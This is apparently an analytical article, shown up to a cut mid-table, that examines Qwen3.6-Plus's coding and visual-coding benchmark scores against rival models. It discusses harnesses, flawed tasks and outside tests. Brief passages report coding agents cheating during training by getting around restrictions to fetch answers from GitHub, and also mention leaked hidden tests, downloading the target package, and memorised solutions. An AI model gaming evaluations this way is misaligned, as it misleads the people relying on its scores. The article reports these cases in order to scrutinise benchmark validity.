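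Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate on the 445 problems was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. This is probably because some of its responses hit the output limit and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue.

Training on a single harness could have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. The similar pass rates for Qwen3.6-Plus in Vats and Golev's test are mildly reassuring, but the test did not include Claude Code or Cline.

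## Alibaba's own tests of repository and terminal work

Alibaba published the launch scores of Qwen3.6-Plus as a picture of a table, with notes on the test settings below. Most readers will have seen the scores in other people's copies, some of which contain errors. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, credits Google's Gemini 3 Pro with the 77.5 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored on a test of code repair in several programming languages. ToolHalla's *Qwen 3.6 Plus Review* makes the same mistake and also credits Gemini with Claude's 43.2 on a test of building software from scratch.

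More reliable copies exist for most of the figures. Qwen's model card for the smaller Qwen3.6-27B gives the scores of Opus 4.5 and of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the open flagship of the previous generation. Z.ai, a Chinese competitor, listed many of Qwen3.6-Plus's scores, including three on coding tests, in the Hugging Face card for its own new model, *GLM-5.1*. Scores that also appear in articles about Alibaba's table match to the decimal, so Z.ai presumably copied them instead of testing the model again. The 78.8 and 73.8 below come from AI Productivity.

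| Tasks solved, % | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.9 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.3 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 59.3 |

The table is good evidence that Qwen3.6-Plus improved on its predecessor, as Alibaba claims. It scored higher on all four tests, by 2.6 to 9.1 points. *Qwen3.6-27B*, an Alibaba Cloud post from later in April, gives the older model's scores with almost the same test notes as the launch post, so Alibaba probably tested both models under the same conditions. The gains could still overstate the improvement in everyday work if the team trained the new model more heavily on tasks like these, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

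Alibaba also found a large gain on YC-Bench, a very different kind of long task. The model runs a simulated startup for a year, choosing contracts and managing staff. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, Qwen3.6-Plus earned $1.05 million in revenue, compared with $352,000 for Qwen3.5-Plus.

### Repairing code

In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a real problem report and a copy of the project's code from before the developers fixed the problem. In the shop example, these would be the complaint about the receipt and the faulty code. The model can explore and edit the files, but it can't see the tests that decide its score. Some of those tests fail on the original code and have to pass after the fix. Others already pass and have to keep passing, which catches fixes that break something else. Nobody reads the patch, so the neatness of the code doesn't affect the score.

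Qwen3.6-Plus and Opus 4.5 differ by about ten of the 500 problems. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 77.8%, one point below Qwen3.6-Plus, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1*.

Alibaba ran its SWE-bench tests in an internal harness that gave the model a command line and file-editing tools. Outsiders don't have this harness, so they can't repeat the test exactly. Alibaba also didn't say whether it ran Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.5's score of 80.9 matches the one Anthropic published, so Alibaba probably took it from there. If so, the two models ran in different harnesses. Liu and Han found differences of about two points between harnesses on problems from this benchmark, which is as large as the gap between the two models.

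The strongest models scored about the same on the benchmark that spring. In May, Alibaba reported scores of 80.4 for Qwen3.7-Max, 80.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 80.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did no better than Opus 4.5 on this benchmark, although it scored six points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Models may also have memorized the answers, because the problems come from public projects and the training data may include the developers' own fixes. OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified in 2026 because it believed the benchmark no longer measured frontier coding ability. Its reasons included tests that reject correct fixes and signs that models had seen the solutions. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), a paper on whether models have learned to solve SWE-bench or memorized it, cites OpenAI's decision.

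Others have also moved away from SWE-bench Verified. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) has a table with Terminal-Bench scores for all eight models listed, but SWE-bench Verified scores for only three.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI scanners that search the records of agents' attempts for such flaws. These include solution files or hidden tests that the agent can find, which raise scores, and missing software packages that make a task impossible, which lower them. The scanners found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, but they missed some cases, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks.

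Alibaba has seen agents look for answers during its own training runs. It used Qwen3.7-Max to monitor attempts at software engineering tasks, and the model flagged 1,618 cases of cheating. The monitored patterns included attempts to get around restrictions and reach the correct answers on GitHub. Alibaba didn't state in the Qwen3.6-Plus launch notes whether the agent had internet access during the SWE-bench test or whether anyone checked for cheating, but the training cases don't show that Qwen3.6-Plus cheated on it.

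SWE-bench Pro works much the same way but has longer tasks, which typically require changes to several files. This makes it closer to what Alibaba means by repository-level engineering, and the models have more room to improve. Qwen3.6-Plus came within half a point of Opus 4.5. It beat GLM-5, which scored 55.1, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 53.8.

These scores come from Alibaba's own version of the benchmark. Alibaba Cloud said that it corrected "some problematic tasks" and evaluated all the models on this version. Using one version for every model is fairer than mixing versions, and removing impossible tasks makes the scores more meaningful. But the notes don't list the corrected tasks or give their number. A company also has more reason to examine the tasks its own model failed, so it is more likely to notice faults in them. Such corrections would favor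 its model even if each one was justified.

Alibaba was right that SWE-bench Pro had faults. Mohl and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found flaws in it, and a second version has since come out. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists the new version with the subtitle "A cleaner, harder-to-game coding benchmark".

The Qwen team's claim that the model "closely matches industry leaders" in code repair is reasonable on these figures. The SWE-bench Pro result supports it best. Support is weakest on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages and where Qwen3.6-Plus was 3.7 points behind Opus 4.5 and less than a point ahead of Kimi K2.5.

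### Working in a terminal

The 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 cover jobs that people do by typing commands, such as compiling a program or setting up a server. The model works in an isolated environment. When it finishes, a program written for that task checks the result, for example by testing whether the server responds, regardless of which commands the model used.

Alibaba used Terminus-2, a harness from the benchmark's makers, and averaged the scores from five runs. Both make the result more trustworthy than the SWE-bench scores, because others can use the same harness and a single lucky run affects the average less.

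Qwen3.6-Plus scored 61.6, ahead of Opus 4.5 at 59.3, GLM-5 at 56.2 and Kimi K2.5 at 50.8. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days* reported that Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, which scores 65.4. AI Productivity still treated Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's flagship when it called Qwen3.6-Plus's result the first time a Qwen model had beaten the flagship on an agentic coding benchmark.

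Even the lead over Opus 4.5 is doubtful, because it is only two tasks. Alibaba gave the model three hours, 32 processors and 48 GB of memory. A longer time limit helps a slow model, and a task that compiles a large program may finish with 32 processors but run out of time with two. Alibaba doesn't state in its notes whether Opus 4.5 had the same resources. The Opus 4.5 score matches the one Anthropic published, so it probably comes from a run with different settings.

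Z.ai used different limits when it tested GLM-5 in Claude Code. It removed the time limits but kept the benchmark's processor and memory limits for each task, according to AlphaNeural's *GLM-5*.

Alibaba changed its settings for Qwen3.7-Max in May, allowing five hours but only 12 processors and 24 GB of memory. Qwen3.7-Max scored 69.7, 8.1 points more than Qwen3.6-Plus. Some of that difference could come from the longer time limit, or the improvement could be larger than the scores suggest because the new model had fewer processors.

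Faulty tasks can shift the scores by more than Qwen3.6-Plus's lead. Z.ai made a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that clears up ambiguous instructions. GLM-5 scored 56.2 on the original and 60.7 on the corrected version, a gain of 4.5 points. Alibaba doesn't mention any corrections to this benchmark, so it presumably used the original. Nobody seems to have published a score for Qwen3.6-Plus on the corrected version.

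Another reason for caution is the score of Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough for some people to run on their own computers. It tied with Opus 4.5 at 59.3 in Alibaba's test of terminal work, but was 3.6 points behind it on SWE-bench Pro. Either a small open model had caught up with a recent Anthropic flagship at terminal work, or the score is a weaker measure of general ability than it seems. The generous resources or training on similar tasks could explain part of the score.

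The benchmark has since moved to version 2.1, and the best models have improved a lot. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.4 on the new version in Terminus-2, according to *openJiuwen* (2026). By November, the highest score in the *Beam* report's table was 90.6. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 61.6 because the versions and some of the harnesses differ. But the new version is now close to being too easy to separate the leading models.

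### Building a project from a description

NL2Repo tests whether a model can write a whole software project. The model starts with an empty folder and a written description of an existing Python package, and has to produce all the files. The scoring program runs the original package's tests on the new code and measures how many pass. This is in some ways harder than repairing a bug, because the model has to decide how to divide the project into files and keep them consistent over hundreds of steps.

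Qwen3.6-Plus scored 37.9, behind Opus 4.5 at 43.2 but ahead of GLM-5 at 35.9 and Kimi K2.5 at 32.0. Of all the launch tests, this one comes closest to testing Alibaba's claim that the model manages a job from breaking down the objective to final refinement, and the score is far from "production-ready".

Alibaba took Opus 4.5's score from the benchmark's official leaderboard but ran the other models itself in Claude Code, with up to 900 turns per task. The 5.3-point gap between Qwen3.6-Plus and Opus 4.5 could therefore be partly due to the harness or the turn limit. The comparison with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 is more reliable if their scores come from Alibaba's own runs.

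An agent with internet access could also cheat on this test by downloading the package it is supposed to write, because the original packages are public. For the Qwen3.7-Max test, Alibaba blocked commands that tried to fetch the package or its repository, but it didn't mention a block in its notes on Qwen3.6-Plus. If there was none, some of the 37.9 could come from copied code.

### Tests with skills and personal agents

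SkillsBench tests how well an agent uses "skills", which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of job. The benchmark has 87 tasks. Alibaba left out nine that depend on outside services and ran the other 78 five times each in OpenCode. It took Opus 4.5's score from the leaderboard, which covers all 87.

The nine missing tasks could change the ranking. A model that scores 50% on the full benchmark solves 43.5 of the 87 tasks on average. If it solves none of the nine, it scores 56% on Alibaba's 78-task version (43.5 of 78). If it solves all nine, it scores 44% (34.5 of 78). The difference in harness could shift the score further.

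Alibaba's posts apparently don't give Qwen3.6-Plus's SkillsBench score in writing, though they do give other models' scores. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 30.0 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 48.2 with the same settings. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, a stronger model that Alibaba previewed later in April, beat Qwen3.6-Plus by 9.9 points, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*.

Later scores from other testers may not be comparable with these. GLM-5.1 scored 58.4 on version 1.1 of SkillsBench in June, according to Hugging Face's *Add SkillsBench v1.1 evaluation result*. That test used the OpenHands harness and ran all 87 tasks three times each. It also gave the agent the skills, but Alibaba's notes don't specify whether its runs did.

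Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench both test the kind of work that people give to OpenClaw, which has several steps and often involves more than programming. The two benchmarks provide less evidence about repository work than the other tests do, but they matter to people who want one agent for both coding and related tasks.

On Claw-Eval, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 58.7, between Opus 4.5 at 59.6 and GLM-5 at 57.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 52.9. These appear to be the benchmark's stricter scores, which count a task only if the model succeeds in all three attempts. A model with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would score about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). These scores depend on consistency, which matters for an agent that works without supervision.

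Alibaba's own benchmark, QwenClawBench, was internal when Qwen3.6-Plus launched, so outsiders could not check its tasks, but Alibaba has since released it. Version 1.1 has 100 tasks in eight areas. A program checks some of the results, Claude grades others against a list of criteria, and the rest are graded using both methods.

In the combined scores, Claude's grade counts only if the program's score is at least 75%. This prevents a model from earning credit for a well-written answer that fails the basic checks, but it also makes the final score jump at the threshold. Suppose the program's score counts for 60% and Claude gives a grade of 90%. A program score of 75% then gives a final score of 81%, while a program score of 74% gives only 44%. Two models of almost equal ability could get noticeably different scores if one of them often falls just below the threshold.

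Alibaba doesn't seem to have repeated Qwen3.6-Plus's QwenClawBench score in writing either. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first of 12 models on Qwen's version 1.1 leaderboard, with a score of 60.5. This suggests that Alibaba didn't design the benchmark simply to favor its own models. However, a Claude model does some of the grading and may give higher scores to answers written in the style of Claude models.

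### The rivals missing from the table

Besides Opus 4.6, Alibaba left out OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were available by then, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro instead of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Qwen team's claim that its model "sets a new state-of-the-art standard" requires a comparison with the best models available. Comparing a model with the previous generation isn't dishonest when the table names the versions, and new models come out so often that any table soon goes out of date.

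Z.ai's card for GLM-5.1, also from April, fills most of the gap:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | NL2Repo | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.6 | 37.9 | 61.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 42.7 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.3 | 49.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 33.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 41.3 | no score in Terminus-2 |

OpenAI's own best Terminal-Bench result for GPT-5.4 was 75.1, in its Codex harness. Part of GPT-5.4's advantage may come from Codex, because the harness can affect scores a lot on this benchmark. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 63.5 in Terminus-2 and 69.0 in Claude Code.

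Qwen3.6-Plus doesn't have the top score in any column. It beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Pro and NL2Repo. Its SWE-bench Pro score is within two points of the best, but on NL2Repo it is almost 12 points behind Opus 4.6. Z.ai also had a stake in the table's results. The SWE-bench Pro column probably mixes scores from the original benchmark with scores from Alibaba's corrected version, so small differences in that column mean little.

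Alibaba's own table doesn't support the "state-of-the-art" claim for repository work either. Opus 4.5, the older Anthropic model, beat Qwen3.6-Plus on all three SWE-bench tests and on NL2Repo. Qwen3.6-Plus led in terminal work, but only among the models Alibaba chose to include.

The same problem affects the next model. Alibaba wrote that Qwen3.6-Max-Preview had the top score on six coding benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0. It reported a gain of 3.8 points over Qwen3.6-Plus on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which makes the score 65.4. That matches Opus 4.6's score in Z.ai's table and is three points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

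### A 35-hour optimization task

Alibaba published much less flattering results for Qwen3.6-Plus in May, while promoting Qwen3.7-Max. It asked several models to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on an AI chip. The chip was a new one from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, and the models had no documentation for it. They had to write code, measure its speed and try again until they stopped finding improvements.

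| Model | Final speed compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10.0 times |
| GLM-5.1 | 7.3 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.3 times |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.1 times |

Qwen3.7-Max worked for about 35 hours and made 1,158 tool calls. Alibaba ended a session after five rounds in a row without a tool call, which it took as a sign that the model had given up. Alibaba didn't report how long Qwen3.6-Plus lasted, so that model may have stopped early or kept working without success.

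This was a single task, but a broader test of the same skill gave similar results. Qwen3.6-Plus produced a faster kernel for 48% of the 50 problems in KernelBench Level 3, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 78% for GLM-5.1, 80% for Kimi K2.6 and 98% for Opus 4.6.

Alibaba was selling a new model, so it had a reason to make the older one look weak. Writing kernels is also a specialized skill that most developers never need. But the task depends on testing and revising code without help, which Alibaba said in April that Qwen3.6-Plus could do, and four of the five models got much further on the task.

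## Turning screenshots and wireframes into frontend code

Visual coding tasks give most of the specification in a picture, unlike bug reports, which describe a problem in words. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six stages: understanding the image, recognizing components, working out the layout, planning the code, writing it and checking the result. Many older systems detected the components first and then assembled the code from them, so a button the detector missed was left out of the page. A model like Qwen3.6-Plus can do most of these stages by itself, but it needs a harness to open the page in a browser.

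### From a sketch to a web page

Suppose a designer draws a sign-up page for the online shop on paper. The left side has the words "Create account", boxes marked "Email" and "Password", and a smaller box containing "Sign up". The right side has a large rectangle with a cross through it.

The model first has to read the handwriting and recognize the elements. All four shapes are rectangles, so it needs other clues. A cross through a box conventionally marks the place for a picture. "Sign up" is an action, which suggests a button. People type in their email addresses, so the box marked "Email" is probably a text field.

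Next, the model works out the layout. In code, elements sit inside containers, which control how they line up and move together. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a screenshot shows the elements but not the containers, so the model has to infer them. Here, it should put the heading, fields and button in one container and the picture in another. If it gave every element fixed coordinates, the page could match the screenshot on the designer's screen but wouldn't adapt to a phone.

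The model then writes HTML for the page's content and structure, and CSS for its appearance. The HTML for the form might be:

```html
<form class="signup">
  <h1>Create account</h1>
  <label>Email <input type="email" required></label>
  <label>Password <input type="password" required></label>
  <button>Sign up</button>
</form>
```

In a larger project, the model would write a component (a reusable piece of interface code) for the text field, or use one the project already has. Frameworks such as React and Vue organize a page into components, but they give the model more to get wrong. In *WebCompass*, Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 180 tasks in React, in Vue and without a framework. All four scored highest without a framework when they built new pages or added features, but not always when they repaired faults.

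Once the code is ready, the harness opens the page in a browser and returns a screenshot to the model, which compares it with the sketch. If the picture is below the form by mistake, for example, the model might correct the CSS and check a new screenshot. Because the original is a sketch, the model can check only the elements and their arrangement.

The comparison step is not fully reliable. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked the instructions for the small-repair tasks in *MT-Web2Code* by hand because current models can miss or misidentify small defects in a full-page screenshot. A model that misses defects such as a wrong margin in other pages will probably also miss them in pages it generated.

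### What a picture leaves out

The code above contains two details that the designer didn't draw. The "password" type hides the characters as someone types them, and "required" stops people from submitting an empty field. Both are sensible guesses from how sign-up pages usually work, and the model has to make many more:

| Missing from the sketch | Question about the sign-up page | Possible guess |
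|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What happens when someone clicks "Sign up"? | Show a success message |
| Other screen sizes | Where does the picture go on a phone? | Below the form |
| Hidden states | What appears if the email address already has an account? | A red message under the field |
| Data | Where does the shop store its accounts? | Nowhere, with sample data in the page |

A wrong guess can be hard to see. A page that shows a success message without creating an account would pass any visual comparison.

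Developers can reduce the guesswork by adding written instructions, screenshots of other states or the original design file. Extra text doesn't always help, though. When Li and colleagues added a written description to a picture of the part a model had to rebuild, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose by 6.3 points, but Kimi K2.6's fell by 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 4.4. The researchers suggest that descriptions leave out fine detail and compete with what the image shows.

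Design files have a different drawback because they can lead models to write rigid layouts. A file from Figma, a popular design program, lists every element with its position, size and style. In *FIGMA2CODE*, Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models an image and this list for each of 213 designs. In a separate comparison with one of the models, ERNIE 4.5, the list raised visual similarity from 0.57 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the ten models tended to copy the exact coordinates and sizes into the code, and all of them used relative units, which adjust to the screen or text size, for less than 5% of their layout values. GPT-5 matched the designs best, but 38% of its style labels contained one-off values, which make a site harder to maintain.

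These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write better code. The measures are also crude. *TaoD2C-Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed positioning is sometimes correct, such as when one element overlaps another.

### What Alibaba claims and shows

Alibaba Cloud's launch post has one paragraph on visual coding. It says the model can generate pages and "refine interactions", and is moving towards modifying pages with tools. Alibaba didn't explain whether the model works out the interactions from the picture, which is much harder, or follows written instructions.

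The paragraph doesn't include any prompts or generated code, so outsiders can't repeat what it describes. In a separate passage on web development, Alibaba praised the model's 3D scenes and games but didn't mention image input. The company also doesn't seem to have published any tests using hand-drawn wireframes.

The launch post also has a table of vision scores, but only as an image. The notes below it mention MathVision, a set of maths problems with images, and V*, which tests whether a model can find small details in large pictures. A high V* score would suggest that the model can read small labels in a screenshot, but neither test involves building a page.

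### QwenWebBench

The launch score closest to visual coding comes from QwenWebBench, Alibaba's internal benchmark of frontend code. Its English and Chinese tasks cover seven categories: web design, web apps, games, SVG (drawings written as code), data visualization, animation and 3D. A program renders each result, and a model that accepts images judges whether the code and the visual result are correct.

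Alibaba turns the judgments into Elo ratings, which depend on how often each model beats the others. The reported ratings are 1501.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 1517.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Alibaba doesn't seem to have given these two figures in writing, so they are less certain than most of its coding scores. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 16.2 points gives Qwen3.6-Plus this chance of winning a comparison:

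1 / (1 + 10^(16.2 / 400)) ≈ 0.477

It would therefore win about 47.7% of its comparisons with Opus 4.5, which is close to a tie. Distinguishing that rate from 50% with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,800 direct comparisons. Alibaba's notes don't give the number of comparisons, a margin of error or the name of the judge. If the judge was a Qwen model, it may have favoured Qwen's style.

It is also unclear from the notes whether any of the tasks include an image. The judge needs to see the finished page, but the model that writes it may receive only text, in which case a model without vision could do well. QwenWebBench is therefore evidence that Qwen3.6-Plus is good at frontend coding, but not clear evidence that it is good at visual coding. Cookie-Bench, an outside test of frontend work, has the same limitation because its tasks are written briefs.

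### Tests that start from an image

Outside tests that give Qwen3.6-Plus design images as input are hard to find. *Vision2Web* (2026) describes a test that would suit Alibaba's claims well, in which models build websites from images and a software agent then uses each site like a visitor and counts the checks the site passes. But the paper dates from March, before Qwen3.6-Plus was released. The main results from Lei and colleagues include five models from the older Qwen3-VL series, the best of which scored 41.1 out of 100 overall, compared with 67.4 for Opus 4.5. That Qwen model is too old for its score to be much of a guide to Qwen3.6-Plus.

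Tests of its predecessor, Qwen3.5-Plus, provide better evidence. The older model's scores are probably a reasonable guide because Alibaba described the new model's multimodal improvement as "steady progress", a more modest phrase than it used for coding. Some of the older model's weaknesses may be less severe in the new one.

The easiest version of the task, copying the appearance of a single page, is close to solved. *PrismaCoder* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an average of 90.7 out of 100 for visual quality on Design2Code, a widely used set of 484 real web pages. PrismaCoder's own 9-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than the leading models, scored 91.5.

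Developers more often change an existing page than copy a whole one. To test this kind of editing, Li and colleagues deleted five sections from each of 53 pages and asked 13 models to restore them one at a time. The models received the damaged page, with a red box around the gap, and a picture of the missing section. Qwen3.5-Plus came fourth with a score of 62.8, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash (65.5), Kimi K2.6 (63.7) and Claude Opus 4.7 (63.0). Kimi K2.6 also judged the results, so its ranking is questionable.

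In a second test, the models had to fix small faults inside red boxes, such as a wrong colour or a duplicated element, without a picture of the correct page. Qwen3.5-Plus came second with 83.3, behind ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro with 83.5. It scored 98.9 for preserving the rest of the page, but only 63.8 when it rebuilt whole sections. A developer should therefore check the whole page after a large change, even if the new section looks right.

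Errors can also build up over several rounds. Li and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 in two ways: with each round building on the model's own earlier edits, as in the normal test, and with every round starting from a correct page. The model got worse over the rounds in the normal test but did about equally well in every round when it started from a correct page. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison for Qwen3.5-Plus. If Qwen models behave the same way, the repeated modification that Alibaba describes could make some pages worse.

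### Pages that look right but don't work

Qwen3.5-Plus did much worse when the page had to work as well as look right. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MV-Bench*, tested five models on dashboards, which are pages of linked charts. In a typical one, clicking a bar in one chart highlights the matching points in another. Each model received a screenshot, the data and a specification of the interactions. The results for Qwen3.5-Plus on 103 dashboards were:

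| Measure | First attempt | After up to three rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboards that ran | 77.7% | 84.5% |
| Visual similarity | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Correct data | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| Working interactions | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Its first attempts had the highest visual similarity of the five models. Kimi K2.5 did best on interactions, but only 11.7% of its interactions worked. The models had the data and the specification as well as the picture, so information missing from the picture can't explain these failures. Some models invented plausible numbers instead of loading the data file. Others left out the interactions or connected them to the wrong chart.

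The repair rounds helped mainly with code that didn't run. An error message often points to the faulty line, but a chart with invented numbers produces no error, so a harness that feeds back only error messages would probably leave such faults in place.

The table exaggerates the contrast between appearance and function, because the two are measured on different scales. Two unrelated dashboards with white backgrounds would look somewhat similar, while an interaction counts only if it meets every condition. The automatic test may also reject some interactions that work in an unexpected way. Even so, 7.7% is very low for a model that had instructions.

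When models have only screenshots, they also have to guess the interactions. *UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 3 to 14 screenshots of each of 95 web apps, with no description of how the apps behave. The models could make up to three repairs if an app didn't build or display. The Qwen model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from the previous generation.

| Model | Apps that ran, % | Visual match (of 100) | Interactions (of 100) |
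|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 71.3 | 36.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 82.1 | 58.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.9 | 73.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.2 | 58.8 | 6.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.6 | 33.2 | 4.6 |

An app that doesn't run gets a visual score of zero. Among the apps that did run, the Qwen model's average visual match was about 71 (58.5 / 0.821), the same as Sonnet 4.6's. But Sonnet 4.6's code ran more often, and its apps did more.

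Chen and colleagues tested versions of a shopping app by clicking "Add to Cart" twice and then opening the cart. In Sonnet 4.6's version, the counter went up and the items were in the cart. Gemini's version looked more like the screenshots, but the cart didn't change.

Interactions that carry information from one page to another were the hardest for almost every model. The Qwen model scored 20.8 on simple interactions such as opening a menu, 8.8 on operations such as filtering a list and 3.5 on interactions that span several pages. Even Sonnet 4.6 scored only 15.8 on multi-page interactions. Most of the scores come from GPT-6 Luna, which read the code and looked at screenshots instead of using the apps. This is a weakness, but GPT-6 Luna ranked the six models in the same order as people who tried 45 of the apps.

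Whole apps also need code that different screens can share and working links from one screen to another. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026) tests both by having models build mobile apps from folders of screenshots, and reports clear gaps in overall quality across six leading models.

### Code that a company could use

A page can look and work correctly but still be unsuitable for a company's website. Large companies keep libraries of approved components, and a button coded from scratch to look like the standard one won't change when the company updates the original.

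Shi and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, tested eight models on 421 designs from commercial platforms. Two frontend engineers had marked which components each design needed and how the code should group, align and position them. The models received the image, a list of the design's layers and documentation for the component library. In a second test, the models also received the engineers' requirements.

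The newest Qwen model in the test was Qwen3.8-Max:

| Qwen3.8-Max's score (of 100) | Without the requirements | With the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of component | 61.8 | 80.0 |
| Component settings | 38.8 | 63.1 |
| Grouping | 59.5 | 64.8 |
| Alignment | 26.4 | 45.8 |
| Positioning | 45.4 | 64.8 |
| Visual similarity | 85.5 | 84.7 |

The requirements improved the code a lot, but the rendered page looked almost the same, so a visual comparison would have missed the improvement. The model still got many alignments wrong even when it had the correct answers, so part of the difficulty is in writing the code rather than understanding the design.

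Qwen3.8-Max was among the best of the eight models and had the highest positioning score without the requirements. Qwen3.6-Plus is older and from a lower tier, so it would probably do no better. These results are a reason to doubt that it can regularly turn a mockup into "production-ready" code without a developer's help.

### Completing the pattern instead of copying the picture

Models fill gaps in a design with what pages usually contain, and the same tendency can make them ignore what the picture shows. In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) took 30 real web pages with repeated elements, such as a column of equally wide cards, and made one element 10% or 20% larger or smaller. They removed that element's size from the code and asked five models to work it out from a screenshot.

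When a card's width had changed, the models gave the correct width 21% of the time and the width of the neighbouring cards 70% of the time. When a font size had changed, they gave the correct size 8% of the time and the size that matched the pattern 80% of the time. OpenAI's Codex-5.3 was by far the best on card widths, at 69%, but it was correct on just 14% of font sizes.

Some models detected the difference but didn't use it in their answers. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated a card's width at about 118%, rounded this to the correct answer of 120%, and then answered 100% because the other cards were that wide. Reasoning for longer may help. ChatGPT-5.3 followed the pattern in 93% of cases when it answered without reasoning and in about 40% when it reasoned at moderate length. But the model determined when to reason, so the cases may have differed in other ways.

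The test probably makes the habit look stronger than it would be in ordinary visual coding. The models were given the code for the neighbouring elements, all set to 100%, which strongly hinted at the wrong answer. A model that starts from a picture alone has no such hint. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test any Qwen models, so it is unclear how often Qwen3.6-Plus makes this mistake.

In the sign-up sketch, the email and password boxes will differ slightly in width because someone drew them by hand, and the model should make them equal. In a finished mockup, making them equal could be a mistake, because the designer may have made one box wider on purpose.

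## Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have tested Qwen3.6-Plus more on written tasks than on design images. Three benchmarks from May and June 2026 compare it with about a dozen other models. They cover building websites from a written brief, handling requests that employees sent to OpenClaw, and upgrading a software project to its next version. No one on the three teams lists Alibaba as an employer, so the company presumably had no say in the tasks, the other models or the settings.

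### Building websites from a written brief

For *Cookie-Bench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 1,000 briefs for web pages and applications. They work for Baidu, a Chinese technology company that competes with Alibaba in AI. They took 514 of the briefs from real users and created the other 486 to cover less common kinds of page. They also reworded the briefs so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering a prompt that had circulated online. Roughly a third are in Chinese, a third in English and a third in six other languages.

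Each model answered the briefs in two ways. In the React test, it worked as an agent inside a project, with tools for editing files, building the project, searching the web and generating images. In the HTML test, it had no tools and returned a single HTML file.

A program called Cookie scores each page in three stages. It first opens the page, and a model that accepts images gives provisional scores from a screenshot and any error messages. An agent then uses the page as a visitor would, while the program records video and sound. Finally, a judge model reviews all the evidence and scores the page for functionality and appearance.

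The second stage can catch faults that don't show in a screenshot. Claude Opus 4.7 made a Super Mario game with all the parts in place, and its provisional functionality score was 8.0. But when the agent played the game, Mario couldn't jump far enough to clear the first gap, so the judge lowered the score to 7.0.

Qwen3.6-Plus came seventh in both tests. These are the total scores of nine of the 13 models:

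| Model | React, with tools | Single HTML file | HTML minus React |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 78.9 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.3 | 78.9 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8 | 78.6 | +0.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.2 | 76.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2 | 74.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.2 | 70.7 | +3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 73.5 | +8.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.3 | 63.1 | +1.8 |

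The separate scores for Qwen3.6-Plus are more uneven than its totals:

| Qwen3.6-Plus's score and rank | React, with tools | Single HTML file |
|---|---|---|
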